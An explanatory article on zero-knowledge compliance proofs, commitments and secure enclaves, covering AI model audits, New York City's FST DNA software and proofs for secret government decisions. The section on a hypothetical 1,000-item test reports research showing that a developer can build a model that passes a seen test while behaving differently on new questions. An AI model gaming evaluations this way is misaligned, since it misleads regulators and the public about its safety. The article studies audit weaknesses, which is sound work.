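# Do privacy-preserving compliance proofs shield AI developers from public scrutiny?

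## What a compliance proof shows, and to whom

An AI developer can give a regulator a mathematical proof that its system obeys a rule without letting the regulator, or anyone else, look inside the system. The regulator can check the proof, but journalists, researchers and the people whose loans or benefits depend on the system learn, at most, that a check took place. Supporters point out that secretive firms and governments might otherwise accept no check at all. Critics fear that officials will certify claims that outsiders can never examine.

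A compliance proof is a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave attestation offered as evidence that a hidden system meets a stated rule. Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics, while enclave attestations rely on a special chip. In banking, for example, American supervisors expect banks to document and test the models they rely on, under guidance known as SR 11-7. Banks respond with validation reports, back-tests and often the test data and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. *ZK-SR117* (2026) sets out a design in which a bank would instead prove that one fixed version of a model, run on one fixed set of validation data, satisfies a list of SR 11-7 controls. An examiner could check the proof in milliseconds without seeing the weights or the data.

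Companies sometimes have legitimate reasons for secrecy. In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) describe the case of TargetSmart, a campaign-data firm that showed its source code and client information to a would-be investor. According to TargetSmart's complaint, the investor represented its chief competitor and leaked the material to them. The paper calls this a verification dilemma, in which a party must either reveal far more than the fact in question or leave the fact unproved. It also proposes criteria for the legal use of zero-knowledge proofs.

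### Commitments

When a model is hidden, the developer could swap it for another halfway through a proof. A commitment prevents this. It is a published value that binds a party to hidden data without revealing it, much like a sealed envelope on the regulator's desk.

Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, described a scheme that cryptographers still use. To commit to a number m, the developer picks a second number r at random, keeps both to itself, and publishes

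C = g^m · h^r

where g and h are fixed public elements of a large finite group (whole numbers that wrap around at some prime, for instance). To open the commitment, the developer reveals m and r, and anyone can redo the multiplication. A model's weights are far more than one number, so in practice a developer would commit to a short digest of them or use a longer version of the formula.

The commitment hides m because r is random. For every possible m there is exactly one r that produces the same C, so even a snooper with unlimited computing power learns nothing. *Speranza* (2023), a paper on software signing, likens the factor h^r to a one-time pad. The commitment binds for a different reason. Suppose the developer could open C in two ways, as m with r and as m′ with r′. Then g^m · h^r = g^m′ · h^r′, and rearranging gives

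log_g(h) = (m − m′) / (r′ − r)

with the division carried out modulo the size of the group. The left side is the discrete logarithm of h, the power to which one must raise g to obtain h. Whoever can cheat can therefore compute that logarithm, and designers count on this taking longer than anyone can wait.

A small example shows both properties, using remainders after division by 23, with g = 2 and h = 3. A developer who commits to m = 5 with r = 4 computes 2^5 · 3^4 = 2,592 and publishes the remainder, 16. But m = 7 with r = 1 gives 2^7 · 3 = 384, which also leaves 16, so an onlooker who sees only the 16 cannot tell whether the developer committed to 5 or 7. The developer can switch between them only by knowing that 3 equals 2^8 in this arithmetic. That exponent is easy to find here because 2 has only eleven distinct powers, but finding it should be infeasible in a group of realistic size.

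Somebody has to choose g and h so that nobody knows the logarithm of h to the base g. Pedersen suggested using a trusted center or a joint coin-flipping protocol for this. A developer who picked h alone, as a known power of g, could open the commitment to any model it liked.

The two guarantees also differ in strength, which favors the developer. Hiding is unconditional, while binding lasts only as long as the logarithm stays hard to compute. Pedersen compared his secret-sharing scheme, which he built on this commitment, with an earlier one that had the opposite balance, and showed that no scheme of that kind can give both guarantees unconditionally. A designer therefore has to decide whose protection may one day fail, and such a failure is no longer a remote worry. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately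 found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement named no algorithms, so an outsider cannot tell from it which commitments still bind. Abrams (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation warned a day later that a cryptographic system behind privacy apps such as Tornado Cash is open to attack with today's computers.

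### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic protocol in which a prover, who holds a secret, convinces a verifier that a statement about the secret is true without revealing anything else about it. The statement is an exact claim, fixed in advance in a form that a computer can check. It could be "The model behind commitment C reaches this score on these questions," but a claim like "The model is safe" has to be turned into a calculation before it can be proved.

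Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. Bamberger and colleagues, including Goldwasser, explain them with a story adapted from the mathematician Ron Aharoni. A man boasts that he can tell at a glance how many needles a pine tree has. His friend pulls off a handful, counts them out of his sight, hides them in her fist and asks him how many she is holding. If his boast is true, he can answer correctly by comparing the number of needles on the tree before and after.

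The definition requires such a game to have three properties. Completeness means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts. Soundness means that if the statement is false, the verifier rejects it whatever the prover does, except with a probability that the verifier can make as small as she likes. A bluffer who must guess a number of needles from 1 to 100 has one chance in a hundred of being right, and one in ten billion of being right five times in a row. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. The friend already knew how many needles she held, so she could have written out the whole conversation herself, and it doesn't tell her how many are on the tree.

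Soundness protects the verifier and zero knowledge protects the prover. Nothing in the definition concerns anybody else.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) groups existing proof systems for AI by what they certify. Some prove that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. Others prove that a developer carried out each step of training on committed data, or only that the training had some property, such as the added noise that a privacy method requires. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which governance techniques are ready for use, rates proofs of a model's outputs as workable for small models, but says their computing cost is orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable for the largest. None of the four vendors it examined offered these proofs.

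### Proofs for everyone and proofs for one reader

The needle game convinces only the friend. A film of it would persuade nobody else, because the two could have agreed on the answers beforehand. The same is generally true of proofs in which the verifier asks random questions. The verifier could have invented the record of such a proof alone, so the record reveals nothing and is not evidence to a third party.

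Anyone can check a publicly verifiable proof. To make one, the prover commonly applies a hash function, a scrambling procedure whose results nobody can steer, to its own messages and uses the output in place of the verifier's questions. The proof is then a file that people can copy and share. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for proving facts about how well a developer trained a language model, produces proofs short enough for later users to check without needing as much computing power as the developer.

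A prover can also make a proof that convinces only one chosen verifier. One way is to prove the statement "either the model passed, or whoever made this proof knows the regulator's private key". The regulator knows it did not make the proof, so it concludes the model passed. A reporter with a leaked copy can't conclude that, because the regulator could have made the proof. The developer and the regulator decide between themselves whether to use this kind of proof or a publicly verifiable one, even for the same model and test. Even a publicly verifiable proof helps the public only if somebody publishes it, along with the commitment and the test.

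### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that encrypts what it holds in memory, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. It can run a hidden model on a test and release only the result. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, who used one to test a model whose weights the evaluator could not see with questions that the developer could not see, describe how it works:

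1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. From these the chip derives a private signing key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and uses it to encrypt everything that the enclave holds in memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops.
3. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the machine takes a measurement of it. This is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the code.
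4. The chip signs these measurements in an attestation, a report that gives the fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. The report must contain a random number from the outside party, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The outside party compares the fingerprint with the value it expects, and sends in its data only if the two match.

What the proof shows depends on where the expected fingerprint comes from. A fingerprint alone shows that some fixed program is running, but not which one. To find out which, someone has to read the source code, build the program from it and get the same fingerprint. If the source code is secret, the public can confirm at most that the program has not changed since an earlier check.

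Trask and colleagues present the enclave as a system that still requires trust. The chip maker must keep its keys safe, and it supplies low-level firmware that outsiders cannot inspect. The cloud provider must not collude with the chip maker. The people who wrote and reviewed the enclave's software must have left no security hole in any layer. If the cloud provider also runs the service that checks the attestation, users must trust it for that too. A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on an honest chip maker, but it does need sound mathematics, an honest setup and correct code. Enclaves require less computing than zero-knowledge proofs, and Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5 percent.

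### A test of 1,000 items

In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a commitment C to a language model. The regulator publishes a test of 1,000 risky requests and a grading program that marks each answer safe or unsafe. The statement to be proved is that the model in C answers at least 95% of the requests safely. The developer's computer runs the model on every request, applies the grading program, counts the safe answers and produces a proof that there are at least 950. The regulator's computer checks the proof and returns "accept".

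The regulator has learned one bit, the difference between pass and fail. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe audit protocols from the research literature that end in just this way. Several things remain unknown:

- The score. A model with 950 safe answers and a model with 1,000 give the same result. Six further yes-or-no proofs would be enough to find the exact number, if the developer agreed to make them.
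- The failures. The model may have given as many as fifty unsafe answers. They may be scattered, or they may cover every question about suicide in the test.
- The model that customers use. The commitment fixes which model took the test, and the developer can still serve another. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, suggest a public registry of audited models, with cryptographic evidence that a prediction comes from the registered one. For a large model, a zero-knowledge proof with every answer runs into the costs above.
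- The quality of the test. The proof is equally valid for 1,000 searching questions and for 1,000 trivial ones, and the grading program may call an answer safe when a doctor would not.

The first two gaps come from the choice of which statement to prove. In *zkLLMPoT*, the public statement includes the claimed result, so anyone who sees the statement sees the number. A regulator that accepts a proof showing only a pass has agreed to receive less information than the technique could provide.

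The last gap is harder to close because a public test lets outsiders judge the questions but also lets the developer prepare for them. Luck and colleagues show that a developer who sees the test before committing to a model can build one that passes but behaves quite differently on new questions of the same kind. They warn of a "false sense of security" and recommend new test data that the developer could not have seen. That helps the regulator, but it prevents everyone else from reading the questions before the certificate appears. Publishing the questions afterwards would partly fix this, as long as nobody uses them again.

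A certificate can thus be mathematically valid but worth very little. Compliance theater means procedures that produce certificates of compliance without testing or changing the conduct they are meant to govern. Cryptography does not prevent this, because a proof can correctly verify a statement that reveals little about that conduct.

### Three kinds of secret

"Privacy" in "privacy-preserving" can refer to personal data, trade secrets or state secrets, and the case for secrecy differs for each.

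Personal data usually belongs to people who are not party to the dispute. A driver could prove that her license is valid without showing her date of birth, and the public loses nothing by not knowing it. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Firms have a legal reason to fear disclosure because, as Bamberger and colleagues note, revealing too much in a public court filing can permanently destroy the secret. State secrets include classified information, and governments also withhold details of investigative tools that suspects could evade if they knew how they worked. American prosecutors have sometimes dropped charges rather than obey an order to disclose such a tool.

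With trade secrets and state secrets, the party that wants secrecy is often the party under examination. Its reasons may still be valid, but secrecy that keeps information from a competitor or a foreign spy would also hide a biased model or an unlawful search.

One proof often hides several secrets. In the bank example, it conceals both the borrowers' records and the bank's model, so when the bank cites its customers' privacy, it is also protecting its own property. Bluemke and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the bundling problem. A driver's license, for example, shows a doorman the holder's height and eye color when he needs to know only that the holder is old enough. Cryptography can separate bundled information, including in ways that benefit the public. A bank could publish its error rates for each group of applicants while keeping every borrower's record hidden, so the borrowers'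 privacy does not explain a decision to publish only a pass.

### Four questions for any compliance proof

The same questions fit a DNA program, a nuclear warhead and a language model:

1. What exactly was proved? The answer is the statement, with its threshold and its test, and seldom the sentence in the press release.
2. About which object? It may be a committed file, a program with a known fingerprint or a physical device, and the one in daily use may be another.
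3. Who could check it? Anyone with a computer, one chosen regulator, or only a contractor whom the developer pays. Where the answer is a single overseer, Bluemke and colleagues ask who watches the watchers.
4. What stayed hidden, and from whom? A regulator may see the failures that a journalist cannot, and the people whose data went into the system may see less than either.

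## New York City's DNA software: an approved program with an undisclosed function

In the first case, a crime laboratory kept a program secret for years, relying on a regulator's approval. The laboratory used no zero-knowledge proof, but a group of lawyers and cryptographers later designed one for cases like this. A judge eventually made the program public, so we can compare what the proof would have caught with what people found by reading the code.

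Employees of New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner invented the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) and software consultants programmed it, according to ProPublica, the nonprofit news organization that later went to court over the code. The office's laboratory used FST on mixtures of several people's DNA, such as a swab from a gun that many people had handled. It used the program in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 until phasing it out at the beginning of 2017. About 50 other jurisdictions, as far away as Montana and Texas, also sent samples to the laboratory.

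### What the program calculated

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), explain how FST worked. It produced a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

Here E is the DNA data from the sample, Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the defendant is one of the contributors, and Hd is the defense's hypothesis that he is not. A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times more probable if the defendant contributed than if he did not. A ratio below 1 favors the defendant.

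FST calculated a ratio at each of 15 places on the genome, called loci, and multiplied the ratios together. It did this four times, once each with genetic variant frequencies for Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic people, and the laboratory reported the lowest result. The laboratory described a ratio of up to 10 as "limited" support for the prosecution's hypothesis, up to 100 as "moderate", up to 1,000 as "strong", and anything higher as "very strong".

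Because the program multiplies the ratios from each locus, a single locus can change the result a great deal. If three loci give ratios of 20, 10 and 0.1, their product is 20, which counts as moderate support. Without the third locus, which favors the defendant, the product is 200, and the jury hears that the support is strong.

### Approval without the code

The laboratory tested FST on 439 mixtures of two or three people's DNA that it had prepared itself, so it knew whose DNA each one contained. In 2010 the DNA Subcommittee of the New York State Commission on Forensic Science voted unanimously to recommend the program. ProPublica reported that the subcommittee voted without access to the source code.

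Casework began in April 2011, and almost immediately the laboratory discovered a problem with the program's math that could skew results. According to a 2017 affidavit by Eugene Lien, a technical leader there, the laboratory took FST offline, recoded parts of it, did a "performance check" and resumed casework in July. It did not tell the state commission about the change or run another full validation study.

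When defendants asked for the source code, the laboratory refused, calling it proprietary. It would not even lend defense experts a working copy to test, Bamberger and colleagues note. Almost all judges admitted FST results anyway, and by 2014 only one state judge, Mark Dwyer of Brooklyn, had ruled them inadmissible. New York courts accept a new scientific method only if scientists in the field generally accept it, and the trial judge in one murder case reasoned that the subcommittee's approval "can easily be equated with general acceptance". Defense lawyers had trouble finding scientists who disagreed, since scientists outside the laboratory could not examine the program.

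### What the first outside expert found

In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in Manhattan, became the first to order the laboratory to hand over the code. The defendant, Kevin Johnson, faced a gun possession charge after police found two guns in his ex-girlfriend's apartment. FST had given a ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. Caproni let Johnson's defense team examine the code but barred them from discussing or sharing it.

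Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a private forensics firm, reviewed the code for the defense. He found a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval, which did not fit the method the laboratory had described in its publications and sworn testimony. At each locus, the function adds up the population frequencies of all the variants in the sample. If the sum reaches 97 percent in any of the four populations, the program deletes that locus from the calculation without telling the user.

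The sum should never exceed 100 percent, but it sometimes did, possibly because of contamination or other testing errors. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the laboratory dealt with this by discarding any locus where the sum came close to 100 percent. Discarding a locus can hurt either the prosecution or the defense. For example, if a sample contains nearly every common variant at a locus but not the suspect's, that is evidence that he did not contribute to the sample, and the function discards that evidence.

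Johnson pleaded guilty, and Caproni sentenced him to 28 months in prison. The public could read Adams's affidavits only with heavy redactions. ProPublica had asked for the code under public-records law in July 2017, but the medical examiner's office refused, citing the security of its computer systems. In September, with help from a clinic at Yale Law School, ProPublica asked Caproni to lift her order. The laboratory did not oppose the motion, and she granted it in October. ProPublica then published the code on the code-sharing site GitHub.

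### The effect on the laboratory's own samples

Outsiders could now run the program. Matthews and colleagues ran it with and without the function on the same 439 mixtures the laboratory had used to win approval. The function deleted data from 104 of them, or 23.7 percent.

They then compared the mixtures with people who had contributed to them and people who had not. For the non-contributors, they chose 40 mixtures that triggered the deletion and tested each against 700 people from a national data set.

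| Effect of switching the function on | People who had contributed | People who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,245 | 28,000 |
| Verbal label changed | 36 (2.9%) | 115 (0.4%) |
| Result became wrong | 3 (false exclusions) | 5 (false implications) |
| Result became right | 1 | 5 |

The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) describes the flaw as tending to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. Matthews and colleagues also report a skew toward implicating people who had not contributed. Their detailed counts support a narrower claim, that the function changed which people the program implicated and how strongly. FST wrongly implicated non-contributors in 23 of the 28,000 comparisons with the function on, and in 23 with it off. Nine of the wrong results had a label above "limited" with the function on, compared with five with it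 off.

Matthews and colleagues call the number of affected samples modest and found no evidence that the laboratory had meant to disadvantage defendants. They fault the laboratory for "sloppy fixes" and for failing to consider how those fixes could affect a defendant. The team included Adams and lawyers from two public defender organizations, so it was not neutral, but anyone who doubts its figures can download the same code. The version of FST from before the 2011 recoding is still not public, so the team approximated it by disabling the function.

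### The laboratory's defense

Lien argued that the laboratory had no duty to report the function because it "did not affect the methodology of the program". The medical examiner's office called Adams's criticisms stylistic and said FST's calculations were reliable. It said it had replaced FST with a program called STRmix because FBI standards were changing, not because of any deficiency. Florence Hutner, the office's general counsel, told Caproni that the office would continue to defend FST. She also agreed to release Adams's affidavits in full, because the redactions had worsened what she saw as a misunderstanding of the code.

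The office also pointed to its regulator, saying in Southeast Missourian's *DNA lab techniques pioneered in New York now under fire* (2017) that a panel of distinguished scientists had intensively reviewed and approved each technique. But in *People v Williams*, Fahey (2020) wrote for the majority of New York's highest court that such an "insular endorsement" could not replace scrutiny by the wider scientific community. Some of the reviewers worked for the agency that had developed the program, and he called a tool whose sole developer is also its sole user "an invitation to bias".

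The court ruled that the trial judge should have held a hearing on FST's reliability before admitting the evidence, but it did not find FST unreliable. It let Cadman Williams's conviction stand because the other evidence against him was overwhelming. In another case that year, an appeals court reversed a conviction and ordered a new trial because the judge had admitted FST evidence without a hearing, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2020). In 2022, a laboratory witness was still testifying about FST's validation at hearings in the New York case *People v Burrus* (2023).

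Chief Judge DiFiore agreed that Williams should have had a hearing, but rejected the majority's view of the laboratory. She stressed that the laboratory had followed national guidelines and that its regulator's experts were highly qualified. She also dated the commission's own approval of FST to July 2011, the month casework resumed with the recoded program. If that date is right, the commission approved a program that had changed since its experts voted on it, and the laboratory had not told the commission about the change.

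### A proof for a program like FST

Bamberger and colleagues reduce the FST dispute to one question. Did the result presented in court come from running the approved algorithm on the data in the case? They propose a way for prosecutors to prove this without revealing the algorithm:

1. The regulator writes a document that specifies the approved algorithm, A.
2. It adds a cover letter confirming that A passed its tests, and signs the whole document digitally. Only the holder of the regulator's private key can produce this signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key, provided they have the document.
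3. The prosecution runs A on the DNA data D and gets a result T. It presents T together with a zero-knowledge proof of the following statement: there exist a document and a signature such that the document contains the regulator's approval, the signature is valid, and the algorithm described in the document gives A(D) = T.
4. The court and the defendant check the proof with verification software.

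The defendant learns only that the document and the signature exist, and never sees either. *Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll and colleagues, 2017) had earlier proposed similar tools for government decisions in general. *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) later presented a working proof of concept for a related problem, in which police use hidden software to collect evidence on peer-to-peer networks.

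The proposed proof differs from the approval that FST actually received:

| | The subcommittee's approval in 2010 | The proposed proof |
|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | The laboratory's tests satisfied a panel of experts | A reported result came from a signed algorithm and stated data |
| About which object | The program before the recoding | Whichever signed algorithm the prosecution ran |
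| Who can check it | The panel, without the source code | The court and the defendant |
| What stays hidden | The code and the working program, from everyone outside the laboratory | The algorithm, from everyone except the laboratory and the regulator |

### What the proof would have caught

If this system had been in place in 2011, the laboratory could not have added the function quietly. Suppose the regulator had signed program A, and the laboratory had then added the function, producing program B. Both programs give the same number for any mixture in which the function deletes nothing. When the function deletes a locus, B generally gives a different number, and the laboratory could not prove that this number came from A. It would have had to report A's result or ask the regulator to approve B. The laboratory would have faced this choice with almost a quarter of its own samples.

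Whether the proof would exclude B depends on how tightly the regulator specifies A. The regulator could sign one exact executable program, but the prosecution would then need a new approval for every new type of computer. It could instead save work by leaving out details it considers irrelevant. Lien considered the deletion irrelevant to the method. A regulator who agreed with him might have signed a specification that let the laboratory choose the loci, and the proof would then have worked just as well for B.

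The laboratory could also have deleted the loci before running the program and called the remaining data D. The statement A(D) = T would then be true, and the proof would be valid. Bamberger and colleagues warn that any such proof needs a separate guarantee that its data are the data in dispute, for instance from an auditor or a court order. The defense would have to compare D with the laboratory's full readings.

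The words "there exist" also leave the version of FST unspecified. If the regulator had signed several versions over the years, the proof would not reveal which one the prosecution had used, and a prosecutor could pick the one that gave the highest number. Naming the version in the statement would prevent this.

No such change would help if the approved method itself is wrong. The program that the subcommittee recommended in 2010 had a mathematical problem, which the laboratory found only after starting casework. A proof would have correctly confirmed that the skewed results came from the approved algorithm. A proof also would not show whether the assumptions behind FST were sound. Mayer Herskovic, a Hasidic man from Brooklyn, received a four-year sentence for gang assault after the laboratory linked him to DNA on the victim's sneaker. On appeal, his lawyer planned to argue that the laboratory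 had never tested FST on a community as insular as his, whose members very likely share many ancestors and therefore much of their DNA.

The subcommittee recommended FST without seeing its code. The design would have helped prevent this because it requires the regulator to specify the algorithm, which is hard to do without seeing it. This benefit has little to do with cryptography.

### The costs of revealing less

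Bamberger and colleagues assess such proofs along five axes, and they find a possible cost on almost every one:

- Better enforcement. A court can punish someone who leaks a secret, but only after the damage, while a proof gives the recipient nothing to leak. Yet the law sometimes benefits from leaks. The U.S. Supreme Court has treated leakiness as a feature that distinguishes trade secret law from patent law.
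- Technological self-reliance. The owner of a secret can hide more than the law would protect even if courts enforced it perfectly. Auditors then have less to work with, and people lose the discoveries that they might have made by chance while reading something else.
- Efficiency. Redacting documents by hand is slow, which encourages people to disclose more than they have to. If proofs become cheap and easy, they may withhold material that they could safely have released.
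- Stickiness. A prover must commit to its data and its rule in advance. This prevents tampering, but it also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. The authors suggest building in alerts and opportunities to reopen the commitment.
- Specificity. Someone has to turn a legal rule into exact steps for a computer, which forces decisions that officials might otherwise leave vague.

FST shows the value of chance discovery. Nobody outside the laboratory knew about CheckFrequencyForRemoval, so no defendant could have asked for a proof that the program did not contain it. Adams found it because he had the whole program. ProPublica then published the code, which let Matthews and colleagues measure the function's effect. If the laboratory had been able to offer a proof in 2016, it could have argued that Johnson already had verification and did not need the code.

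This objection is weaker where defendants now get nothing. Courts often let police keep an investigative tool entirely secret, and often deny defense experts even a copy to test. A proof would give those defendants something, as long as courts did not also use it to justify refusing disclosure in cases like Johnson's.

Bamberger and colleagues therefore want policymakers to discuss four questions before they adopt a proof:

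1. Once the proof has verified the property in question, what is the value of keeping the rest secret?
2. If the law currently requires full disclosure, would a proof in its place cause a loss of chance discoveries?
3. Is the proof worth its complexity and burden, and who should bear that burden?
4. Does the need for exactness force new policy choices, and how should people resolve them?

### When the secret is not legitimate

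FST fails on the first of these questions. The authors conclude that there was no good reason to keep its algorithm secret, and that where secrecy is unjustified "there should be no secret at all". They offer their design only for a program similar to FST but with a legitimate reason to stay hidden, such as software that finds child sexual abuse material online.

Somebody has to enforce this condition, and courts have been slow to do so. The laboratory had used FST for five years before Caproni ruled that it had no legitimate proprietary interest in withholding the code from the defense. Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge that courts generally defer to claims that secrecy is necessary for security. A laboratory that could offer a proof might find it even easier to avoid justifying its secrecy.

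In *Law Enforcement Privilege*, Wexler (2025) has since proposed that judges ask what restrictions the police had placed on access to the information before the dispute began. If a court's protective order could match those restrictions, the judge should normally order disclosure to the defense. Caproni's 2016 order gave the defense this kind of restricted access, and it was enough for Adams to find the function. For defendants, a protective order can therefore be better than a proof. Caproni's order did less for the public, which had to wait until October 2017 to see what Adams had found.

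### Who decides what counts as a change

Bamberger and colleagues respond to some of these concerns by arguing for a precise definition of what is approved. The regulator approved FST without one, so it was unclear whether fixing a bug or recompiling the program for another operating system would void the approval. Employees of the medical examiner's office apparently made that decision by default. A regulator who had to sign a specification would have to decide how much change to allow, and they think this would bring the choice into the open.

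It would at least bring the choice to the regulator. The signed document stays secret under the authors' design, including how much detail it gives about the algorithm, so the public could debate that choice only if the regulator published it separately. The authors propose something similar for tax audits, where a review board's procedure for certifying an auditing algorithm could be public while the algorithm stays secret.

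In September 2017, New York's forensic science commission met in closed session to discuss an article on FST by ProPublica and *The New York Times*, and its members could not talk about the meeting afterwards. The chair said he wanted to avoid jeopardizing any future investigation.

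## Proofs that secret government decisions followed the rules

The proof designed for the DNA software would have been shown to one court and one defendant. In three other proposals, a government proves to the public that officials followed the rules when making secret decisions, such as who gets a tax audit or whose email the police may read. The third proposal also allows the law itself to be secret.

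### The same rule for everyone

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, start from a modest goal that they call procedural regularity. It means that officials make decisions under an announced set of rules and apply the rules consistently in each case. A taxpayer facing an audit could then know that a formula picked her, and not an official with a grudge. The authors trace the idea to the American constitutional right to due process, and they want computer systems to guarantee four things:

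- The agency used the same policy for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the policy before it knew whom the decisions would affect.
- The policy and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controlled any random choice.

Publishing the source code would not guarantee that an agency followed the rules. Published code doesn't show that the agency ran it on a particular person's case. Most people cannot read code, and even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do. If the system learned its rule from data, the code reveals only the method of learning. Publication can also help tax cheats by revealing the warning signs that auditors look for.

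The authors argue that publication is not necessary either, because an agency can publish three commitments instead: A to its policy, B to a person's data and C to the decision. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the policy in A, applied to the data in B, produces the decision in C. Anyone can see that A is the same for everybody and that the agency published it before the decisions began. If someone later sues, a court can order the agency to open the commitments, and the agency cannot substitute a different policy.

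### A lottery that applicants could check

Kroll and colleagues apply their method to the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the State Department awards 50,000 green cards a year to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. Some applicants suspect the government picks its favorites. Winners can face reprisals from people who believe they won by secretly collaborating with American agencies. The 2012 lottery initially produced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management.

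Opening up the lottery completely would not solve these problems. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a draw and get the same winners. Applicants also don't want the public to know that they applied. The authors propose the following instead:

1. Long before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its software in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. It also publishes a commitment to all the applications.
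2. The department and outside groups jointly produce a random number, for example at a public ceremony. All the random choices in the draw follow from this number, which makes the draw repeatable.
3. The department announces the results with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software produced them from the committed applications.
4. An oversight body reads the software and checks that it does what the immigration statute requires.

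Applicants still have to trust the oversight body, since they can read the statute but not the software. The proof also does not show that every application came from a real person. The department could invent applicants and, if one won, give the place to a friend. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest borrowing methods from research on electronic voting.

### The work left to courts and legislators

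The paper states that procedural regularity does not make a policy good, since an agency could apply an unjust formula consistently to everyone. It leaves judgment of the policy itself to courts and politics. Legislators often write vague laws because they cannot agree on details or foresee every case, and judges settle the meaning when disputes arise. Software needs exact instructions, so a programmer may end up settling the meaning instead, without expertise in the policy or accountability to voters. The paper therefore recommends that legislators be more specific about what a program must do, and that programmers build systems that a court can review afterwards.

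Some legal standards may never fit this kind of proof. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) points out that zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves can verify mathematical statements, or that a certain program ran, but not subjective, unstructured properties. These methods can verify that a lottery ranked its applicants by a random number but not that a search was reasonable, and citizens are more likely to argue about the search.

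Kroll and colleagues also suggest that lawmakers could encourage private companies to use these tools by requiring those that don't to disclose their code and inputs, at least to courts. This would give companies a strong reason to produce proofs, but it would also let them use proofs to avoid disclosure. It therefore matters a great deal whether courts keep the power to open the commitments.

### Sealed surveillance orders

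American law enforcement agencies can request people's data from technology companies under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. Many of these requests rely on an order from a federal judge, who often seals the order and forbids the company to tell the customer. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from American agencies, covering 57,392 accounts, figures the public knows only because Google chose to report them.

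Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, has complained that courts forget about sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. Hardly anyone appeals, because the targets don't know about the orders, companies save money by cooperating, and agencies fear that a higher court might set a precedent against them. Smith proposed that courts publish a cover sheet with basic facts about each sealed order.

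Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, developed this idea into a system built around a public ledger, a log that anyone can read and nobody can edit:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order, along with at least the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency posts a commitment to the request it sends to the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order.
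3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that it supplied only what the order and the request covered.

After the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment. If the court keeps the order secret, the public will at least learn that it refused, according to MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*.

The software that Frankle and colleagues built lets a party prove three kinds of statement. The party can prove that it knows what a commitment contains and could therefore open it. It can prove that two commitments contain the same thing, for example that the email address in the agency's request is the one the judge approved. It can also prove that its commitment matches one of a large group, which keeps the public from learning which judge approved the request and when.

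These proofs would make some abuses much harder. In 2016 authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A forged order would have had no matching commitment from a judge, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof. But the proofs would not show whether a judge had good grounds for approving a real order.

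### Adding up secret numbers

The courts would also publish statistics using secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from private numbers without showing them to one another. Each judge would split her figure into twelve shares and send one to each of twelve federal appeals courts. Any eleven shares would reveal nothing about the figure.

In a simplified example with three courts, only the last two digits of each sum count. A judge who issued 14 orders sends the courts 52, 75 and 87, which add up to 214. A judge who issued 3 orders sends them 40, 91 and 72, which add up to 203. Each court adds its two shares, and the results are 92, 66 and 59. Those add up to 217, so the judges issued 17 orders between them, and no court has seen either judge's number.

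The courts could publish totals, such as the number of orders in drug cases, and also thresholds, such as how many courts issued more than ten orders for data from Google. Frankle and colleagues tested both, with the federal judiciary's roughly 900 judges in mind:

| Task | Reported performance |
|---|---|
| Total, with 300 judges all computing together | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Total for 1,000 judges, through twelve appeals courts | Less than 20 seconds |
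| Threshold, through twelve appeals courts | Reached nearly 250 judges; large tests took tens of minutes |
| Creating one zero-knowledge proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking one zero-knowledge proof | About a third of a second at most |

The team simulated all the judges on one computer with made-up data, and its times for the appeals courts exclude the time needed to send shares. Even so, computing time looks like a minor obstacle for statistics that courts might publish once or twice a year. The team expects thresholds to work for the whole judiciary, given enough time.

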